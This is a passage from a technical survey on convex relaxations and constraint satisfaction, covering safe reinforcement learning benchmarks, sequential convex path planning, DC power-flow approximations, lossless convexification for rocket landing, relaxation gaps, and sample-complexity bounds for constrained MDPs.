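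Both groups compared their methods with CPO on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives average costs for four environments that both used.

| Environment | CPO, tested by Sun and colleagues | FCPO | CPO, tested by Belouadah and colleagues | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26.5 | 29.8 | 26.9 | 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 30.3 | 31.4 | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| Ant | 14.3 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 24.5 |
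| Humanoid | 0.2 | 5.9 | 18.3 | 18.0 |

In both studies, CPO met the limit in the two locomotion tasks and exceeded it in the two navigation tasks. Belouadah and colleagues also measured costs of 28.1 for CPO on a hopping robot and 33.3 in a task where a car must press buttons. CSPO stayed within the limit in all nine of their tasks. CPO's violations are far smaller than the theoretical 1,400, but they remain at the end of training.

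Sun and colleagues report that CPO exceeded the limit in four of their eight tasks. One of those four results, for CarCircle, is doubtful because CPO's reward and cost are identical to another method's, down to the standard deviations. FCPO exceeded the limit only in PointGoal and CarGoal, though by more than CPO did. It earned more reward than CPO in all eight tasks. Raising FCPO's penalty σ from 5 to 40 didn't bring its cost within the limit in either Goal task.

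Sun and colleagues plotted training curves from five runs, but the average costs in the table come from a separate evaluation of agents trained with a single random seed, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. The evaluation does report the spread between test runs. In PointCircle, CPO had a mean cost of 15 but a standard deviation of 59, so some test runs must have gone far over the limit. Belouadah and colleagues trained with five seeds but reported interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

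The comparison also includes C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. C-TRPO still had average costs of 28 to 35 in three of the four navigation tasks. Because the method relies on estimated costs, a trust region that is safe in theory can include unsafe policies in practice.

### Repeated linearization of a path

Sequential convex programming applies the same idea to motion planning. The planner starts with a guessed path, linearizes the constraints around it, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the solution. A trust region usually limits how far the path can move in each iteration.

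Suppose a waypoint must stay outside the unit disk used earlier, and let n be the unit vector from the disk's center toward the waypoint's current position. The linearized constraint keeps the new position p in the half-plane nᵀp ≥ 1. This constraint is a restriction, so every solution is safe at its waypoints, though not necessarily between them.

Suppose the guess is the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), with ten evenly spaced waypoints, and the robot can move at most 0.6 between neighboring waypoints. A safe path exists, because nine such moves cover 5.4 and the shortest safe path has length 4.51. The two middle waypoints are at x = −0.22 and x = 0.22. Linearization requires the first to satisfy x ≤ −1 and the second x ≥ 1, which pushes them apart horizontally instead of moving them up or down around the obstacle. They would have to be at least 2 apart, which exceeds the 0.6 limit,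 so the convex problem has no solution.

Planners usually add slack variables, which allow a waypoint to violate its half-plane constraint for a penalty. The problem then always has a solution, but in this example the solution is unsafe. Suppose the planner minimizes the sum of squared distances between waypoints plus the slack penalty. Every half-plane has a vertical boundary, so moving off the horizontal axis would lengthen the path without reducing the slack. The waypoints therefore stay on the axis and spread out somewhat. Linearizing again gives the same half-planes and the same solution, so the planner has converged to a path straight through the disk, and raising the penalty doesn't help.

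Positive slack at the end reveals this failure but doesn't prove that the original problem has no solution. Moving the starting guess slightly upward tilts the half-planes, and repeated solutions can then lift the path over the disk. A guess slightly below the axis can lead to a path under the disk. The outcome depends on the starting guess, even though the solver finds the global optimum of every convex subproblem.

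Linearizing the robot's motion adds another error. Suppose a wheeled robot turns by 0.5 radians and drives one meter. A linear model built around driving straight ahead predicts it will end up 1 meter forward and 0.5 meters to the side, but it actually ends up 0.88 meters forward and 0.48 meters to the side. The real robot can therefore hit an obstacle even if all the planned positions lie outside it. This error disappears if the planner's successive paths converge, because the last linearization is then exact at the final path. If the planner stops earlier, some error remains.

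### Linear models of the power grid

Grid operators also rely on linearized constraints when they decide how much power each generator should produce. If two points on the grid have voltages V₁ and V₂ and phase angles φ₁ and φ₂, and the line between them has reactance X and no resistance, the power flow from the first to the second is

V₁V₂ sin(φ₁ − φ₂) / X.

The widely used "DC" model sets all voltages to their nominal value of 1 and replaces the sine with its angle, so the flow becomes (φ₁ − φ₂)/X. Despite its name, the model describes alternating current. It makes dispatch a linear or convex quadratic program for typical cost functions, which can be solved fast enough for electricity markets with thousands of locations.

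The approximation is good when angles are small. At 30 degrees it overestimates the flow by about 5 percent. The true flow can't exceed 1/X at nominal voltage, but the DC model has no such limit. If customers need 1.2/X, the model gives an angle of 1.2 radians, although no angle can deliver that much power.

Kyri Baker proved more generally in *Solutions of DC OPF Are Never AC Feasible* (2021) that, under modest assumptions about the network, no dispatch from the DC model satisfies the full AC equations. OPF, or optimal power flow, is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that the grid can carry. For the standard DC model without losses, the main reason is conservation of energy. The model sets total generation equal to total demand, but in a real grid, lines with resistance turn some of the power into heat, so generation must exceed demand. If demand is 100 megawatts and losses are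 2 megawatts, a dispatch of exactly 100 megawatts can't balance the grid.

This argument holds only if some line with resistance carries current and the generators produce exactly what the model prescribes. In practice, some generators automatically adjust their output to cover the difference. A DC model that includes estimated losses can also get total generation right, so conservation of energy alone doesn't rule out its solutions.

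Even if DC dispatches are "never feasible," they don't all endanger the grid. A shortfall of 2 percent is routine. An overloaded line or a voltage outside its limits is more serious, and the DC model can miss both because it ignores reactive power and treats all voltages as fixed. Operators need to check the dispatch against the AC equations to find such problems.

### Keeping every step feasible

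A linearized constraint can be made safe by adding a quadratic term. Suppose the gradient of a constraint function C changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then for any step Δ,

C(θ + Δ) ≤ C(θ) + ∇C(θ)ᵀΔ + (L/2)‖Δ‖².

If the right side is at most zero, the new point satisfies the constraint. This condition is convex in Δ even when C is not, so it is a convex restriction built around the current point.

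For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, its reward rises with θ, and its excess cost is C(θ) = θ² − 1. The true value of L is 2, and the policy starts at θ = 0.5. The table shows the largest step each constraint allows.

| Constraint | New θ | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic, L assumed to be 1 | 1.08 | 0.17 |
| Quadratic, L = 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Quadratic, L assumed to be 4 | 0.91 | −0.17 |

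Overestimating L makes the step shorter than necessary, while underestimating it can make the new policy unsafe.

Robust safe gradient flow is a family of algorithms based on this idea. With step size h and a positive constant a, each update must satisfy

ahC(θ) + ∇C(θ)ᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give a short proof that every update stays feasible. Substituting this condition into the quadratic bound gives

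C(θ + Δ) ≤ (1 − ah)C(θ) − ½(1/h − L)‖Δ‖².

If h is less than both 1/a and 1/L, and the current point is feasible, neither term on the right is positive, so the next point is also feasible. The factor 1 − ah also limits how quickly the policy can approach the boundary. With ah = 0.5, each step keeps at least half of the remaining margin.

Chen and colleagues use the method to tune controllers that steer toward a target while a separate safety filter keeps them away from obstacles. The constraint is that the controller must be stable without the filter. This condition has an explicit formula for the linear systems they study, so the algorithm can compute C and its gradient exactly. It estimates only the objective from simulated runs, and errors in those estimates can't make an update infeasible.

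In reinforcement learning, the algorithm must also estimate the constraint. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proves that updating a policy that appears safe produces a safe policy with any chosen probability below one, if each update uses enough episodes. The method can also recover from an unsafe policy if the violation is small.

They tested it on two simulated robots that each had to reach a target among five obstacles. The first could move in any direction and started with a safe policy. The second had to steer like a wheeled vehicle and started with a random policy that was usually unsafe. The table shows the percentage of policies during training whose estimated cost met the limit.

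| Method | Moves in any direction | Steers |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| Quadratic bound | 99.96% | 99.83% |

The quadratic bound produced fewer unsafe policies than CPO, but in 1,500 updates of the first robot the difference was about one per training run. The gain in reward was clearer, especially for the second robot. With 400 episodes per update instead of 100, the first robot had no unsafe policies.

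The theorem probably doesn't explain these results. In the first test, even a policy that never collides has a margin of at most about 0.3. The paper's formula requires roughly 900,000 episodes to estimate the cost to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence, far more than the 100 used. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be conservative for this environment.

A policy can also meet the cost limit and still collide often. Each step in a collision adds 0.99 to the total cost, and each safe step subtracts up to 0.01. Over 50 steps, the limit guarantees only that about half of runs avoid collisions. For the second robot, each safe step subtracts up to 0.05, so a policy could meet the limit and still collide in every run. The quadratic bound helps enforce the constraint as the designer wrote it, so it doesn't correct any weakness in that constraint.

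Reusing old data can reduce the number of new episodes needed. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) corrects for the difference between old and new policies by weighting each old run. The weight is a product of one ratio per step, so the bound on estimation error can grow exponentially with the length of a run. The paper also extends the guarantee to a series of updates. If the individual risks must add up to at most 5 percent over 1,500 updates, each update can have a risk of only about 0.003 percent. The required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the inverse risk, so this limit adds fewer episodes than its size suggests.

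For neural networks, L is usually unknown, and a cautious estimate can make learning very slow. Even with the right L, the method excludes some safe policies. A single quadratic constraint restricts each update to a ball that contains the current policy and lies entirely within the feasible set. Every policy on the straight line between one update and the next is therefore safe, so the algorithm can never cross an unsafe region. For example, a path that starts above an obstacle stays above it, even if the route below is much shorter.

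## Convexifying the set of allowed controls

A planner can also enlarge the set of allowed controls once, before solving, and rely on a theorem that the optimum stays within the original set. The best-known example is rocket landing, where an engine's minimum thrust makes the allowed set nonconvex. In two dimensions, the set is a ring whose hole contains the forbidden low thrusts.

Lossless convexification fills the hole in the set of allowed controls, but under certain conditions the relaxed optimum stays out of it. Luo, Echigo and Açıkmeşe (2024), in *Revisiting Lossless Convexification*, report that engineers have tested the method in real-world experiments and use it as a baseline for Moon landings. The original guarantee applies to thrust that can change at any moment, and Luo and colleagues show that it can fail for the step-by-step plans that computers produce.

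### A slack variable for thrust

Let u(t) be the engine's thrust at time t, divided by the lander's mass. It is a vector, and its size must satisfy

ρ_min ≤ ‖u(t)‖ ≤ ρ_max.

The planner minimizes fuel use, which is the integral of ‖u(t)‖ over the flight. The relaxation that Malyuta and colleagues describe adds a slack variable σ(t) with

ρ_min ≤ σ(t) ≤ ρ_max and ‖u(t)‖ ≤ σ(t),

and minimizes the integral of σ(t) instead. These constraints are convex. If ‖u‖ = σ, the thrust obeys both original limits. If ‖u‖ is less than σ, the thrust may be below the minimum. In effect, the relaxed engine can burn the fuel for a thrust of σ and deliver less. That wastes fuel, so an optimal plan usually has no reason to do it.

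Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard optimality condition in control theory, makes this precise. It assigns each component of the lander's state a costate, the rate at which the optimal objective value rises with that component. At each moment, the optimal thrust minimizes q(t)ᵀu among all thrusts with ‖u‖ ≤ σ, where q(t) is the vector of costates for velocity. Because q(t)ᵀu is linear in u and the allowed thrusts form a ball, the minimum lies on the ball's surface, where ‖u‖ = σ, unless q(t) is zero.

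For a lander in constant gravity, q(t) changes linearly with time, so it is zero at no more than one instant unless it is zero throughout the flight. A wrong thrust at a single instant does not affect the motion.

For general linear systems, the theorem needs two main conditions. First, the system must be controllable, meaning thrust can steer it from any state to any other. Controllability prevents q from staying at zero over an interval of time unless every costate is zero. Second, a transversality condition must hold, which rules out that exception. The exception can arise when the vehicle could reach the best final state with less than the minimum thrust.

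The theory also allows some convex limits on position, such as a cone above the landing site that keeps the lander clear of nearby terrain. If the path can run along the cone's surface for a while, the proof needs further conditions. Obstacles such as a pillar are harder to handle, because Malyuta and colleagues generally assume that constraints on the state are convex.

### Three steps on a grid

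Planning software usually divides the flight into steps and holds the thrust constant during each one. A small example shows what can go wrong. A vehicle's position changes by u at each step, the size of u must lie between 1 and 2, and the changes over three steps must add up to 0.5. The goal is to minimize the sum of the sizes of u.

The relaxation minimizes σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃, and each σ is at least 1, so its optimum is 3. One optimal solution is u = 1/6 at every step, which always violates the minimum. No safe plan achieves 3, because every push would need a size of exactly 1, and three pushes of +1 or −1 can't add up to 0.5. The true optimum is 3.5, with two pushes of 1 forward and one push of 1.5 backward.

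The loss depends on the distance:

| Distance to cover | Relaxed cost | True cost | Best safe pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1, 1, −1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 2.9 | 3 | 4.9 | 1.95, 1.95, −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 |

At a distance of 2.9, the true optimum is 63 percent higher than the relaxed bound. Three forward pushes would overshoot, so the vehicle must go backward for a whole step.

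For distances below 3, going slightly farther doesn't raise the relaxed problem's minimum objective value, so the optimal u need not lie on the surface of its ball. At a distance of 4, the minimum rises at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. Any solution with |u| below σ would have an objective value above 4, so every relaxed optimum obeys the limits.

If the vehicle could switch at any moment, it could cover the distance of 0.5 by thrusting forward at size 1 for 1.75 time units and backward at size 1 for 1.25. That plan is safe and has an objective value of 3, so the extra 0.5 in the objective is due entirely to the time grid. But the multiplier on the motion equation is still zero, and a solver could still return the unsafe constant thrust of 1/6.

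### How many steps can violate the minimum

Luo and colleagues call a problem a long-horizon case if every slack variable is at its minimum and the final state is the best one the end condition allows. The three-step problem with a distance of 0.5 is such a case. They call all other problems normal and prove that, for these, the relaxed optimum violates the thrust limits at no more than n − 1 grid points, where n is the number of state components. The result holds with probability one after an arbitrarily small random change to the dynamics.

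The proof uses linear algebra. Let A and B be the matrices that determine the next state from the current state and thrust, and let η be the vector of prices at the end of the flight. A violation at step i of N requires

ηᵀA^(N−i)B = 0.

In a normal case, η is not zero. If n steps violated the limits, the n components of η would have to satisfy all n of these conditions. After the random change, the conditions are independent enough that only η = 0 satisfies them all, which contradicts η being nonzero.

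The random change matters only in contrived cases. Luo and colleagues constructed a problem with three state components in which three of ten steps violated the minimum. Changing one coefficient by 10⁻⁷ reduced the number of violations to two, the most the theorem allows.

They also planned a 60-second descent to the Moon. The lander has three position and three velocity components, so the theorem allows up to five violations. In this simple model, the Lagrange multiplier for velocity again changes linearly from step to step, so in a normal case it can be zero at no more than one step. The results agree with this, with one violation for 10 and 50 steps and none for 30 and 300.

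A single violating step means six seconds of forbidden thrust when the trajectory is divided into 10 steps, and 1.2 seconds when it is divided into 50. The theorem limits the number of violating steps but not how far the thrust falls below the minimum. Luo and colleagues suggest raising such a thrust to the minimum without changing its direction. The resulting error in the final state shrinks roughly in proportion to the step length.

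### Flights that last too long

Long-horizon cases are a more serious problem because every step can violate the minimum. Luo and colleagues' lander can accelerate itself by between 2.25 and 6 meters per second squared. It starts with a downward speed of 50 meters per second and must end with one of 5. In 60 seconds, offsetting lunar gravity and slowing down takes an average upward acceleration of

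1.62 + 45/60 = 2.37,

which is above the minimum. In 200 seconds, it takes only 1.62 + 45/200, or about 1.85. The relaxed plan for 200 seconds throttled down accordingly, and all 20 of its thrusts were below the minimum. A real engine would have to spend part of its thrust in other directions.

To repair such plans, Luo and colleagues split the flight in two. The engine runs at minimum thrust in a fixed direction during the first part, and the relaxation plans the second. If the first part is long enough, the remaining problem becomes normal and the n − 1 bound applies. If it is too long, the plan is further from optimal than necessary. A bisection search, which repeatedly halves an interval of possible switching times, finds a time just past the point where the problem becomes normal.

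In the example with a distance of 0.5, the vehicle could first push backward with size 1. After 1.25 time units it is at −1.25, and it must then push forward at the minimum size to cover the remaining 1.75 in the remaining 1.75 time units. The repaired plan therefore costs almost exactly 3, less than the best plan on the original grid, because the search can move the switching time.

For the 200-second landing, seven rounds of bisection gave a switching time of 98.4 seconds, but one violation remained in the second part. The guarantee also requires Slater's condition to hold for every switching time in the search range, but Luo and colleagues could not check this directly for this example.

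### Limits on direction and engines that switch off

Landers also need to limit their tilt. If n̂ points straight up and the thrust may tilt by at most θ, the constraint is

n̂ᵀu ≥ ‖u‖ cos θ.

The tilt constraint is nonconvex for angles above 90 degrees. Malyuta and colleagues replace ‖u‖ with σ, which makes the constraint linear in u and σ. For every angle, the combined relaxation of tilt and minimum thrust also requires the system to be controllable even if it can thrust only at right angles to n̂. This condition fails in the simplest model of a lander, because sideways thrust has no effect on altitude.

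*Discrete-Time Lossless Convexification for Pointing Constraints* (Luo, Spada and Açıkmeşe, 2025) proves the same bound of n − 1 violations on a grid for tilt limits below 90 degrees. It also covers engines that can shut down, so that the thrust is either zero or between the two limits. For these engines, the bound for motion in a plane is 2n − 2, because the allowed directions form a wedge with two edges and up to n − 1 violations can occur along each edge. In three dimensions, the wedge becomes a cone with infinitely many edge directions, and the proof gives no bound.

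The test case was a simulated quadrotor landing in two dimensions, with thrust between 1.2 and 1.6 times its weight and a tilt of at most 55 degrees. The relaxation had no solution when the motors had to stay on, which proves that no plan that keeps them on exists on that grid. Allowing them to shut down gave a plan with one violation, compared with a theoretical maximum of six. Meeting the controllability condition required adding 10⁻⁵ to some coefficients of the dynamics.

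A three-dimensional version also had one violation. Adding a term that favored shutting down the motors raised the number to two. The term is useful because the relaxed objective wrongly counts at least the minimum thrust even when the motors are off.

Some thrusters have only a few fixed settings. *Geometric Conditions for Lossless Convexification in Linear Optimal Control with Discrete-Valued Inputs* (2025), a paper on spacecraft rendezvous, proves that relaxing these settings to their convex hull is lossless for linear systems under certain conditions, including a stronger version of controllability. The paper leaves constraints on the state to future work.

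### Between the grid points

Few engines can change thrust instantly. *Lossless Convexification for Linear Systems with Piecewise Linear Controls* (Kiami, 2024) therefore lets thrust vary linearly between grid points. Thrust can then meet the minimum at both ends of a step but fall below it in between. For example, thrust that changes linearly from 1 unit leftward to 1 unit rightward passes through zero.

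Kiami's algorithm plans with a raised minimum ρ̃ and limits the change in thrust per step to

2√(ρ̃² − ρ_min²).

By the Pythagorean theorem, if the thrust is at least ρ̃ at both ends of a step, it then stays at or above ρ_min throughout the step. Raising a minimum of 1 to 1.1 allows a change of about 0.92 per step. Up to 2n + 2 steps (14 for the lunar lander) can still violate the original limits. The proof assumes that with a large enough ρ̃, the optimal plan would respect the limit on changes even if that limit were not imposed.

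As in the disk example, position constraints can fail between grid points. Upadhyay, Ganguly and Chatterjee (2026), in *Exact solutions to a class of constrained optimal control problems*, keep the thrust constant within each step but enforce the position constraint at every moment. Under a form of Slater's condition, a convex problem whose plan has k adjustable numbers has the same optimal cost whether the constraint applies at all times or only at k well-chosen moments. Their method searches for the moments that make the optimal cost as high as possible, using a convex solver to find the best plan for each choice.

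They tested the method on a 21-second landing in which two position coordinates had to stay equal, so that the lander descended along a 45-degree slope. A known disturbance accelerated one of these coordinates by sin t. A standard solver reported a feasible plan when the constraint was enforced at 100 evenly spaced moments. But no plan existed when it was enforced at 99 evenly spaced moments and at 17.34 seconds, which falls between two of them. The full problem enforces the constraint at every moment, including these 100, so it has no solution either.

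A finer grid would not remove the infeasibility. Staying exactly on the slope requires the difference between two components of the thrust to equal 3.71 + sin t at every moment, where 3.71 is the acceleration due to gravity. Thrust that is constant during a step can't do this, however short the step is. But if the difference equaled the average of 3.71 + sin t over each step, the two coordinates would stay within about 4 millimeters of each other, so a tolerance of one centimeter would remove this obstacle.

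In tests without the disturbance, the lander's two coordinates started with equal positions and velocities. Under these conditions, a lander that is on the slope at every grid point also stays on it in between, so these tests can't reveal violations between grid points. In one of them, the global search took 49 to 129 seconds, while a discrete version of lossless convexification with 200 steps took 1.5 seconds and reported an objective value 0.7 percent higher. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend their full method for planning before a flight rather than during it.

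### Mixtures of controls

A more general relaxation works for any set of controls, even one as small as an engine's two settings. At each moment, the planner may choose a mixture of controls, with weights that add up to 1. The system then moves with the weighted average of the velocities that the individual controls would produce. These mixtures, called relaxed controls or Young measures, represent very rapid switching between the controls.

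Henrion, Kružík and Weisser (2019), in *Optimal control problems with oscillations, concentrations and discontinuities*, give a simple example. A position y has velocity u and must be 0 at times 0 and 1. The cost is the integral of

(u² − 1)² + y².

The first term is zero only if u is +1 or −1, and the second only if y is 0. No ordinary control can keep both at zero, because a position with velocity +1 or −1 doesn't stay at 0. An equal mixture of +1 and −1 has an average velocity of zero, so it keeps the position at 0 with zero cost. The ordinary control u = 0 also keeps the position at 0, but its cost is 1.

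An ordinary control can approximate the mixture by alternating between +1 and −1 over N equal intervals, where N is even. The position then repeatedly rises to 1/N and returns to 0, and the cost is 1/(3N²), or about 0.003 with 10 intervals. Faster switching brings the cost as close to zero as desired, but no ordinary control makes it exactly zero.

The Filippov–Ważewski theorem generalizes this. *Sufficient conditions for the absence of relaxation gaps in state-constrained optimal control* (Augier, Korda and Rios-Zertuche, 2025) states it for systems whose velocities don't grow too fast or change too abruptly with the state. For every relaxed path and every distance ε above zero, some real path from the same starting point stays within ε of the relaxed one. But the theorem doesn't determine which side of the relaxed path the real one runs on, so if the relaxed path touches the edge of the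 safe set, nearby real paths may leave the set.

### A corridor with no width

Suppose a robot can move only with velocity (1, 1) or (1, −1), diagonally upward or downward. An equal mixture of the two has velocity (1, 0), so the relaxed robot can drive straight ahead. If the robot must stay in a corridor of zero width along the horizontal axis, the relaxed problem has a solution, but the real problem has none because every real path leaves the corridor immediately.

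If the corridor has a half-width of 0.01 and a length of 1, a real path exists. The robot starts in the middle, first turns after 0.01, and then turns every 0.02, so it needs 50 switches to reach the end. A robot that can switch only 10 times needs a half-width of at least 1/21, or about 0.048. The relaxation doesn't capture this requirement because it puts no penalty on switching and no limit on how fast the robot can switch.

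*The gap between a variational problem and its occupation measure relaxation* (Korda and Ríos-Zertuche, 2022) gives a similar example in which a real path exists but has a higher cost. The path must stay at y = 0, and its cost at each point is the difference between its slope and the nearer of +1 and −1. The only real path has slope 0 and a cost of 1, while the relaxation allows a mixture of slopes +1 and −1 with a cost of 0. The difference between the true and relaxed optimum is called a relaxation gap. If the path could stray even slightly from y = 0, a fine enough zigzag would have a cost of 0 and close the gap.

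### When the relaxation has no gap

Planners can compute these relaxed optima with an occupation measure, which records how long the system spends at each combination of time, state and control. Like an occupancy measure in a CMDP, it turns the problem into a linear program, but an infinite-dimensional one. If polynomials describe the system and its constraints, a sequence of finite convex problems gives lower bounds that approach the relaxed optimum under mild conditions.

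Augier and colleagues prove that this relaxation has the same optimal cost as the one with mixtures of controls. An occupation measure can also combine several whole paths, but this doesn't lower the optimum, because at least one of those paths has a cost no higher than their average. Augier and colleagues also give two conditions under which the relaxed optimum equals the true one, the lowest cost that real paths can reach or approach.

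One condition is that the relaxed optimal cost stays the same when the boundaries of the safe set and the target set are removed. If relaxed paths that stay off the boundary can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost, real paths have room to follow them without leaving the safe set. The corridor with half-width 0.01 meets this condition because the straight path runs through its middle. The zero-width corridor fails it because the corridor is all boundary, so removing the boundary leaves nothing.

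The other condition is that at every boundary point, some control moves the system into the safe set at a speed above a fixed minimum. Velocity (1, −1) does this at the upper wall of the wider corridor, and (1, 1) does it at the lower wall. The theorem also requires either an open target region or no restriction on where the path ends, because a real path generally ends only near the relaxed path's endpoint.

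This inward-pointing condition is hard to meet for vehicles controlled through their acceleration. A car that reaches a wall at speed keeps moving toward it even under full braking, so no control meets the condition there. Removing states from which the car can't stop may help, but under full braking the car's state may then move along the boundary of the remaining set rather than inward.

If neither condition is known to hold, Augier and colleagues give a bound on the gap:

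true optimum − relaxed optimum ≤ relaxed optimum on a smaller safe set − relaxed optimum.

The smaller set keeps a margin from the original boundary, and the target set must shrink too. For example, if the relaxed cost is 10 on the full set and 10.3 with a margin of one centimeter, the true optimum lies between 10 and 10.3. The bound needs the same mild assumptions about the system's velocities as the Filippov–Ważewski theorem, and these must also cover the running cost.

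To certify such a bound, a planner needs an overestimate of the cost on the smaller set and an underestimate of the cost on the full set. The sequence of convex problems provides only underestimates. The planner can get the overestimate from any explicit relaxed path that stays within the smaller set, without constructing the rapid switching that would imitate that path.

### Gaps from averages and from spirals

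A limit on the average along a path can create a gap even in a simple problem. In another example from Korda and Ríos-Zertuche, a continuous path must always be at height 0 or 1, so it must stay at one height. The goal is to minimize its average height, which must be at least 0.1. The path at height 0 violates this limit, so the true optimum is 1. The relaxation also allows an occupation measure that combines 90 percent of the path at 0 with 10 percent of the path at 1, which has an average height of only 0.1.

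Switching can't reproduce this combination, because a continuous path can't jump between the two heights. Choosing one path at random before each run would meet the requirement only on average, as with the warehouse robot's coin toss.

A gap can also occur when the safe set is an ordinary ball. Augier, Korda and Rios-Zertuche (2025), in *Young measure relaxation gaps for controllable systems with smooth state constraints*, construct an example in four or more dimensions. The dynamics are smooth, the cost is nonconvex in the controls, and the system can travel between any two points of the ball without leaving it. The true and relaxed optima are equal without the safety constraint, but the true optimum is higher with it.

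The proof starts with a safe region that spirals around a straight relaxed path. A real path can stay close to the relaxed one but must wind around it to remain in the region. The system can move in the winding directions only through complicated maneuvers, much as a car moves sideways only by driving back and forth while steering. The cost of winding therefore doesn't disappear as the real path approaches the relaxed one. The inward-pointing condition fails only along a single curve on the boundary, so testing it at randomly chosen boundary points would almost certainly miss the failure.

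## What it costs to restore the original constraint

After solving a relaxed problem, a planner can check whether the solution satisfies the original constraint and how far it might be from the best safe solution. If the solution is unsafe, the planner can get a safe one in several ways, each of which lowers the reward or requires more data or computing time.

### Reading a certificate

Suppose a policy in the one-state example takes the risky action 25 percent of the time. It earns 0.25 and meets the cost limit of 0.3. The Lagrangian bound shows that no safe policy earns more than 0.3, so this policy is at most 0.05 short of the optimum. That 0.05 bound is a certificate that anyone can verify without knowing how the planner found the policy.

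Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization*, give the general rule for minimization. If a solution satisfies the original constraints, its objective value exceeds the true optimum by no more than it exceeds a certified lower bound on the relaxed optimum. The bound must be certified because a solver that stops early may report a value above the relaxed minimum, which isn't a valid lower bound. The original constraint can also be checked through the relaxed model if the model's maximum error is known. If the model puts a load 3 kilograms under its limit and can be wrong by at most 2 kilograms, the real load is under the limit too.

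A large difference between a solution's value and the bound can mean that the solution is poor or that the bound is loose. The warehouse robot's slow route earns 4, while the Lagrangian bound is 7. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an improvement of up to 3, although no safe route earns more than 4.

Learned policies are harder to test because engineers can only estimate expected cost from a finite number of episodes. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25 and each episode costs either 100 or nothing. If a policy's true average cost is 20, about 170 episodes give an even chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit. If the true average is 24, the same chance requires about 5,000 episodes.

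### Planning with a margin

A planner can allow for such errors by tightening the constraint. If it can estimate average cost in the one-state example only to within 0.05, it plans for a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.3. The true cost then stays within 0.3, but the planned reward falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

In a CMDP with randomized policies, the slack of the safest policy limits how much reward a small margin gives up. Suppose that policy's cost is ξ below the limit. Following it in a fraction m/ξ of runs, and the optimal policy in the rest, creates a margin of m. If rewards are nonnegative, this loses at most a fraction m/ξ of the optimal reward. In the one-state example, the fraction is 0.05/0.3, or one sixth, and one sixth of the optimal reward of 0.3 is 0.05, the loss found above. If ξ were 0.06, the same margin could lose five sixths of the reward. If the margin is larger than ξ, no policy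 is feasible.

In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) add a margin to every constraint in the linear program. With a simulator, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find a policy with no violation and a reward within ε of the optimum. The best earlier method without violations needed on the order of 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, that is 10⁴ samples instead of 10¹⁰.

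### The price of zero violation

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals for an agent that learns from a simulator. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may violate the constraint by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not violate the constraint at all. In both cases its reward must be within ε of the optimum. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required numbers of samples are

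relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The Slater constant ζ is the largest slack any policy can achieve, measured as a discounted sum. The bound for the relaxed problem is the same as for a problem without constraints.

The strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where (1 − γ)ζ is the slack per step. In the one-state example, the slack is 0.3, so the factor is about 11. With a cost limit of 0.01, the factor would be 10,000, and with a limit of zero, the bound would be infinite.

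This factor comes from the margin's effect on reward. To lose at most ε of reward, the planner can use a margin of only about ε times the slack per step. The error in its cost estimates must be no larger than that margin, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the error. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor in the worst case.

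Three newer papers extend these results. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows d constraints. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes the simulator, so the agent must learn from whole episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) studies long-run averages. In the table, L is the number of steps per episode. M is the sum of two quantities, one measuring how long the process takes to settle and the other how much its starting state matters.

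| Source | Setting | Violation up to ε | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | discounted, simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Buckley and colleagues | discounted, simulator, d constraints | dSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | d³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Liu, Li and Yang | episodes, no simulator | SAL³/ε² | SAL⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Wei and colleagues | long-run average, simulator | SAM/ε² | SAM/(ε²ζ²) |

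In all three settings, ruling out violations of a single constraint multiplies the bound by one over the square of the per-step slack. Wei and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable for long-run averages too. In another version of their paper, they tighten the constraint by εζ/32, which is less than 0.001 for ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.3.

The dependence on the number of constraints, d, may come more from the proofs. With five constraints, the strict bound is 125 times as large. But Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier bound for relaxed feasibility that grows only with the logarithm of d, although it also grows with the square of S.

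### Safety in every episode

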